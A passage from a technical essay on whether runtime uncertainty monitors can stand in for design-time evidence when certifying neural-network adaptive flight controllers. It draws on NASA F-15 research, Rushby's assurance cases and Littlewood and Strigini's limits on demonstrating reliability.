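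Making 3,000 simulated failures independent and representative is much harder than running them, which at ten seconds each would take a little over eight hours of simulated flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that test results predict reliability in service only if the test cases are statistically representative of the inputs in service. For example, simulating a stabilator jammed at 3,000 slightly different angles would reveal very little about a missing wingtip.

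The remaining 5% of doubt matters too. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that engineers can rarely be certain of a claim about safety or reliability. Suppose an engineer is 95% sure that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the engineer is wrong, the monitor might in the worst case miss everything, so the average miss rate to plan for could be as high as

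0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.051

or about one in 20. This is a very pessimistic way to treat the doubt, since a monitor that has just caught 3,000 failures is unlikely to be useless. But the doubt would have to be much smaller before a cautious assessor could ignore it. Being 99.95% sure that the miss rate is below 1 in 2,000 would bring the worst-case average down to 1 in 1,000, and would take about 15,200 trials without a miss.

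### Whether the warning comes in time

Lowering a monitor's threshold can make it warn earlier, but it also causes more false alarms. At 20 frames a second, an hour contains 72,000 frames, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame would produce 72 false alarms an hour. At the F-15 flight computer's rate of 80 frames a second, it would produce 288. No crew would tolerate this, and a system that switched the network off at every alarm would hardly ever use it.

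Waiting for several suspicious frames in a row reduces false alarms, but its benefit is limited because gusts, unusual manoeuvres and other causes of false alarms last for many frames. If frames were independent, requiring three in a row would reduce the 72 false alarms an hour to about one in 14,000 hours and delay a real warning by only 0.15 seconds. Suppose instead that after one false frame, the next has a 90% chance of being false as well. The monitor then produces about 7.2 separate runs of false frames an hour, and nearly six of them last for at least three frames. Getting below one false alarm in 1,000 hours would require 86 frames in a row, which takes 4.3 seconds.

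A delay of 4.3 seconds may be too long. In the simulations by He and colleagues, 257 of the 569 failed runs ended within 1.8 seconds (180 steps of 0.01 seconds) of the pilot's first command, and another 241 ended within the next second. A monitor that waited 4.3 seconds would have been too late in at least 498 of the 569 cases. These runs are not typical of a real aircraft, because the researchers varied the controller's settings widely and commanded the largest possible movements in all three axes at once. Still, they show how quickly an adaptive controller can fail.

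The warning must also leave time for recovery. If an aircraft becomes unrecoverable three seconds after damage and the fallback needs two seconds to stabilise it, the monitor has one second to gather evidence and switch to the fallback. Engineers can calculate this time limit for failures they have simulated, but not for unknown damage.

A staged response, like that of the F-15's floating limiter, could avoid some of this conflict. The first response would be milder, so triggering it by mistake would have a smaller effect, and its threshold could be lower. But this helps only if the milder response is safe.

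### Whether there is a safe action

Switching the network off and relying on the conventional controller is safe on a healthy aircraft, but may not be on a damaged one. Damage makes the data unfamiliar and the network uncertain, and it also makes the conventional controller's model of the aircraft wrong. The conventional controller may therefore be least able to fly the aircraft when the network is least certain.

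Switching to the fallback after an alarm can be a mistake even when the alarm is informative. For example, if 100 aircraft are damaged, the network might save 70 and the fallback 50. If the monitor raises an alarm on 40 of them, the network might save 20 of those and the fallback 15. The alarm is informative, because the network fails in half of these cases and in only a sixth of the others. But switching after every alarm would save 65 aircraft, five fewer than leaving the network on. To be useful, the monitor has to identify the cases in which the fallback would do better, and none of the three estimates contains any information about the fallback.

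The F-15 flights give the premise some support. With its left stabilator locked at trim, the aircraft flew at least as well without adaptation as with it. Disconnecting the network is a reasonable response to moderate failures like that one. But the main reason to carry a learning controller is to handle worse failures, in which the conventional controls are not enough.

Other actions have the same difficulty. Freezing the weights may stop the network partway through a correction. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, lists returning software to a saved earlier state as another common remedy. For a learning network, this would mean restoring the last weights that had a narrow error bar, but after damage those are probably the weights learned for the undamaged aircraft.

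An automatic response can be more dangerous than the fault it is meant to handle. Rushby describes American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 whose displays went blank on 12 May 1997 while the pilots were trying to recover from a major upset. The display system had measured a roll rate of more than 40 degrees a second, treated it as implausible and reset itself, but the reading was correct. The designers had assumed that an extreme reading meant a faulty signal. A novelty detector that blocked extreme data from a damaged aircraft would rest on the same mistaken assumption.

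A monitor doesn't need a complete diagnosis to choose an action. Rushby gives the example of NASA's Faultfinder system for jet engines, where a pilot has only four options: do nothing, reduce power, shut the engine down or discharge the fire extinguisher. Diagnosis beyond what the pilot needs to choose among them has no value. A learning controller might have a similar list: leave the network alone, limit its output, freeze it or switch it off. A single uncertainty estimate is unlikely to be enough to choose among these, because the best choice also depends on how the aircraft is flying and how much further its control surfaces can move.

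### Whether ordinary methods can verify the monitor

The fifth premise is the closest to true. A monitor's code can stay fixed, so reviews, structural tests and proofs apply to it as they do to other flight software. Jacklin and colleagues describe AutoFilter, a NASA tool that generated Kalman filter code, with annotations that let a theorem prover check that the code obeyed certain safety rules. The Confidence Tool may have contained a filter of this kind.

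A monitor's reliability depends on its reference data, thresholds and statistical assumptions as well as on correct code, and each of these needs evidence. Engineers can prove from the code that a novelty detector rejects every frame outside its boundary, but not that 40 seconds of simulated flight put the boundary in the right place. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of healthy flights will trigger an alarm, they would need about 300 representative flights without an alarm. Those flights would have to cover the range of weights, weather, altitudes and pilots expected in service, and some changes to the aircraft would require new reference data.

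The Confidence Tool needs less data, but engineers have to show that its assumptions about the noise and the network's fixed functions hold in every flight condition. That is very hard for damage because they do not know what the damaged aircraft will be like.

False assumptions have caused serious incidents in certified systems. Rushby recounts how a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, went through a series of wild excursions in August 2005. The unit that supplied its motion data restarted when two of its accelerometers were faulty, but the restart procedure assumed that at most one could be faulty. The autopilot then responded to essentially random inputs. Rushby adds that monitoring the assumption directly would not have been feasible, because software cannot always tell which components are faulty.

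### The case for certifying partly in flight

Rushby gives the best case for moving some assurance into flight. In his view, traditional methods have become so effective that accidents seldom happen in conditions that designers anticipated, so attention has turned to unanticipated ones, such as major structural damage. Software that tries to keep control in those conditions has to adapt. A check made at that moment can describe the aircraft's particular situation, which evidence gathered before the flight cannot do.

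*How Do We Certify for the Unexpected?* argues that if methods for preventing loss of control move some software adaptation to runtime, some of the assurance and verification should move to runtime too. The paper calls this "just-in-time certification".

Rushby would organise the evidence as an assurance case, which sets out explicit safety claims, the evidence for them and the argument connecting the two. A standard such as DO-178B mostly prescribes the evidence and leaves the claims and argument implicit. *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems* (Rushby, 2009) explains that this difference matters for adaptive systems because standards rely on the lessons of earlier systems. They work well in conservative fields but are likely to be less effective where innovation outpaces that experience.

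In an assurance case, the part that engineers can analyse formally has the form

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

Engineers prove before flight that the system S meets the requirement R if the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ are true, and software checks the assumptions during flight. For a learning controller, the assumptions might be that sensor noise stays below a certain level, that the aircraft's response lies within a given family of models, and that the control surfaces have not reached their travel limits. The requirement might be that the tracking error stays below a limit.

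This gives the runtime estimates a clearer use than judging whether to trust the network in general. Software can measure the remaining surface movement directly, and residuals like those in the validity index could test the noise assumption. Checking that the aircraft still belongs to the assumed family of models is much harder, but a novelty detector might reveal some cases where it does not. Jacklin similarly suggests that software might monitor the conditions an adaptive controller needs in order to work.

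Monitoring also has a logical limit. It can enforce what computer scientists call safety properties, which state that something bad never happens, but not liveness properties, which state that something good eventually happens. "The network will eventually learn the right correction" is a liveness property, and a monitor can never show that it is false, because the network might still succeed later. Rushby's solution is to add a deadline. A monitor can check that "the tracking error falls below two degrees within three seconds of a failure", but it can detect a violation only after the three seconds are over, which may be too late.

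Rushby illustrates deadlines with an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in February 2005 because their tanks had run empty while other tanks still held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the system chose the healthier one to send the commands. That computer calculated the correct commands, but a fault kept it from sending them. The backup did not take over because the computers' own health reports did not show that both had failed. A separate check that the pumps ran at least once an hour would have exposed the problem. The case favours monitoring what a system does over relying on its own health reports, and the same applies to a network's error bars.

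Even so, Rushby states that runtime methods should not replace the traditional methods used before deployment. He wants runtime methods to cover the unanticipated conditions that the traditional ones leave out.

### The case against very small failure rates

Littlewood and Strigini are sceptical of claims to have shown that complex software almost never fails. They argue that nobody can demonstrate that software meets the usual requirement for airliners, fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, to show this at 95% confidence. They do not consider the requirement itself unreasonable, because a system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an airliner has many critical systems.

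Finding and fixing faults does not solve this problem. As testing of one command and control system continued from the 40th failure to the 130th, total testing time rose from 6,380 units to 74,364, while the average time between failures rose from 289 units to 1,054. Nearly twelve times as much testing made the software less than four times as reliable, because tests find the frequent faults first and leave the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

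Any repair may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to regain confidence is to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure. An online-learning network changes itself many times a second, so no version of it runs long enough to build up such a record. Because the learning rule does not change, engineers could reasonably test whole episodes of damage and learning instead of individual sets of weights, but they would again face the problem of finding thousands of representative episodes.

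Aviation relies on disciplined development, simple designs, redundancy and long experience with similar systems, as well as testing. Supporters of runtime monitoring can argue that a monitor is no worse than tests before flight if neither can demonstrate such a low failure rate, but that comparison leaves out the other evidence. A learning controller is weakest on simplicity and experience. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining different kinds of evidence raises the level of reliability that engineers can demonstrate, but not by enough.

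### Replacement, partial credit and supplement

A runtime monitor could replace design-time evidence entirely, reduce how much of it is needed, or only add to the existing protection.

| Role of the estimate | Evidence about the network | Evidence about the monitor and fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | None that its output is correct | They catch and survive every dangerous output, to the full safety target |
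| Partial credit | A weaker claim, such as a dangerous output no more than once in 10,000 hours | A stronger claim: measured miss rate, warning time and recovery for named failures |
| Supplement | The same as without the estimate | The estimate does no harm |

On the evidence so far, runtime estimates cannot fully replace design-time evidence. The claim about safe action is false in some cases of damage, and engineers cannot yet support the claims about tracking and timing.

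Partial credit is more promising, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose that engineers must show that undetected dangerous outputs occur less than once in ten million hours. Testing this directly, at 95% confidence, would take 30 million hours without a failure. Alternatively, they could show that the network produces a dangerous output less than once in 10,000 hours, which takes 30,000 hours of testing, and that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, which takes 3,000 trials. Multiplying the two rates gives the same target with about a thousandth of the testing. (Being 95% sure of each claim leaves up to a 10% chance that at least one is wrong, so real figures would have to be somewhat higher.)

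A network that produces one dangerous output every 10,000 hours would take 30 million hours to produce the 3,000 dangerous outputs naturally, which is as long as the direct test, so engineers have to create them artificially, for example by corrupting weights or simulating damage. The saving is real only if the monitor catches natural errors about as often as artificial ones. It may not, because corrupted weights produce sudden, large errors, whereas a network that has learned the wrong thing may make smooth, consistent errors.

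Partial credit is easiest to justify if a manufacturer claims only that the monitor prevents the network from making a healthy aircraft dangerous. Engineers know what normal flight looks like and can simulate thousands of realistic faults in the network. Claiming that the monitor makes the network safe to depend on after the aircraft is damaged would require the evidence that is hardest to obtain.

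The NASA authors mostly wanted runtime estimates to supplement design-time evidence. Gupta and Schumann write that monitoring tools must augment verification and validation because the theory of machine learning does not provide enough rigorous help. Jacklin and colleagues likewise expect certification to require a combination of analysis, tools and simulation. Neither paper proposes dropping pre-flight evidence. Jacklin's 2008 proposal for continuous monitoring went a little further towards replacing it.

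### Could the tool guarantee a maximum error?

Jacklin and colleagues come closest to suggesting full replacement of design-time evidence when they remark that a modified Confidence Tool might guarantee the network's maximum error for certification. The tool's 95% bands could not guarantee a maximum, but a different calculation could do so under stronger assumptions.

Suppose a network's output is a single weight and the noise in its training targets never exceeds 0.1. If the targets so far range from 0.12 to 0.28, the true weight must lie between 0.18 and 0.22, since no other value is within 0.1 of all of them. An output of 0.20 is then guaranteed, not just likely, to be within 0.02 of the true weight.

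The method also responds well to damage. If a new target of 0.8 arrives, the weight must lie between 0.7 and 0.9, which contradicts the earlier data. The software would immediately detect that one of its assumptions had failed, and could then discard the old data and start again with a maximum error of 0.1.

The guarantee still depends on three conditions that are hard to meet on a damaged aircraft. First, the network needs measured targets, which the second-generation F-15 controller did not have. Second, engineers need a firm limit on the noise, but a loose panel or bent sensor can add vibration they never measured. Third, the network's fixed functions must be able to represent the damaged aircraft. If they can't, the software may find that no weights fit, or it may find weights that fit the data so far but fail at the next speed.

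Certification also requires a commitment before flight, but the maximum error is known only after the data arrive. Gupta and Schumann's threshold for the modelling error applies across the whole operating envelope, while a runtime calculation gives the error at only one point in it. An error currently below the threshold does not guarantee that the error will be below it after damage.

Engineers can guarantee a maximum output more easily than a maximum error. For example, they can cap the network's output at ±0.3, but if the correct output is 0.8, the error is at least 0.5. The cap limits both the harm the network can do on a healthy aircraft and the correction it can provide on a damaged one.

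### Adding more tools

If no single estimate is good enough, several can be used together, as Jacklin and colleagues at NASA recommend. But they also warn that combining tools does not ensure success, because nobody knows how much more confidence several tools deserve than one. They take this warning from Mats Heimdahl, a software engineering researcher, and apply it to their own proposal. Heimdahl was discussing N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program in the hope that they will make different mistakes.

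The uncertainty can be large. Suppose the Confidence Tool, the validity index and the novelty detector each miss 10% of dangerous outputs. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same output in only 0.1% of cases. But if a faulty sensor makes all three miss the same output in 2% of cases, while each still misses 10% overall, the combined miss rate is about 2%, or 20 times higher. Testing each tool on its own cannot show which rate applies, because the separate results would be the same in both situations.

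Adding tools also increases false alarms if any one of them can raise the alarm. Requiring two to agree would reduce false alarms but increase missed detections. Engineers also have to verify the reference data and thresholds for every extra tool.

Heimdahl's warning is a reason to test the tools together. Engineers could run 1,000 simulated failures with two of the tools attached to the same network. Suppose each tool missed 100 failures. If both missed about ten of the same ones, that would suggest they fail independently, and the pair would miss far fewer failures than either tool alone. If both missed the same 60, adding the second tool would have reduced the misses only from 100 to 60.
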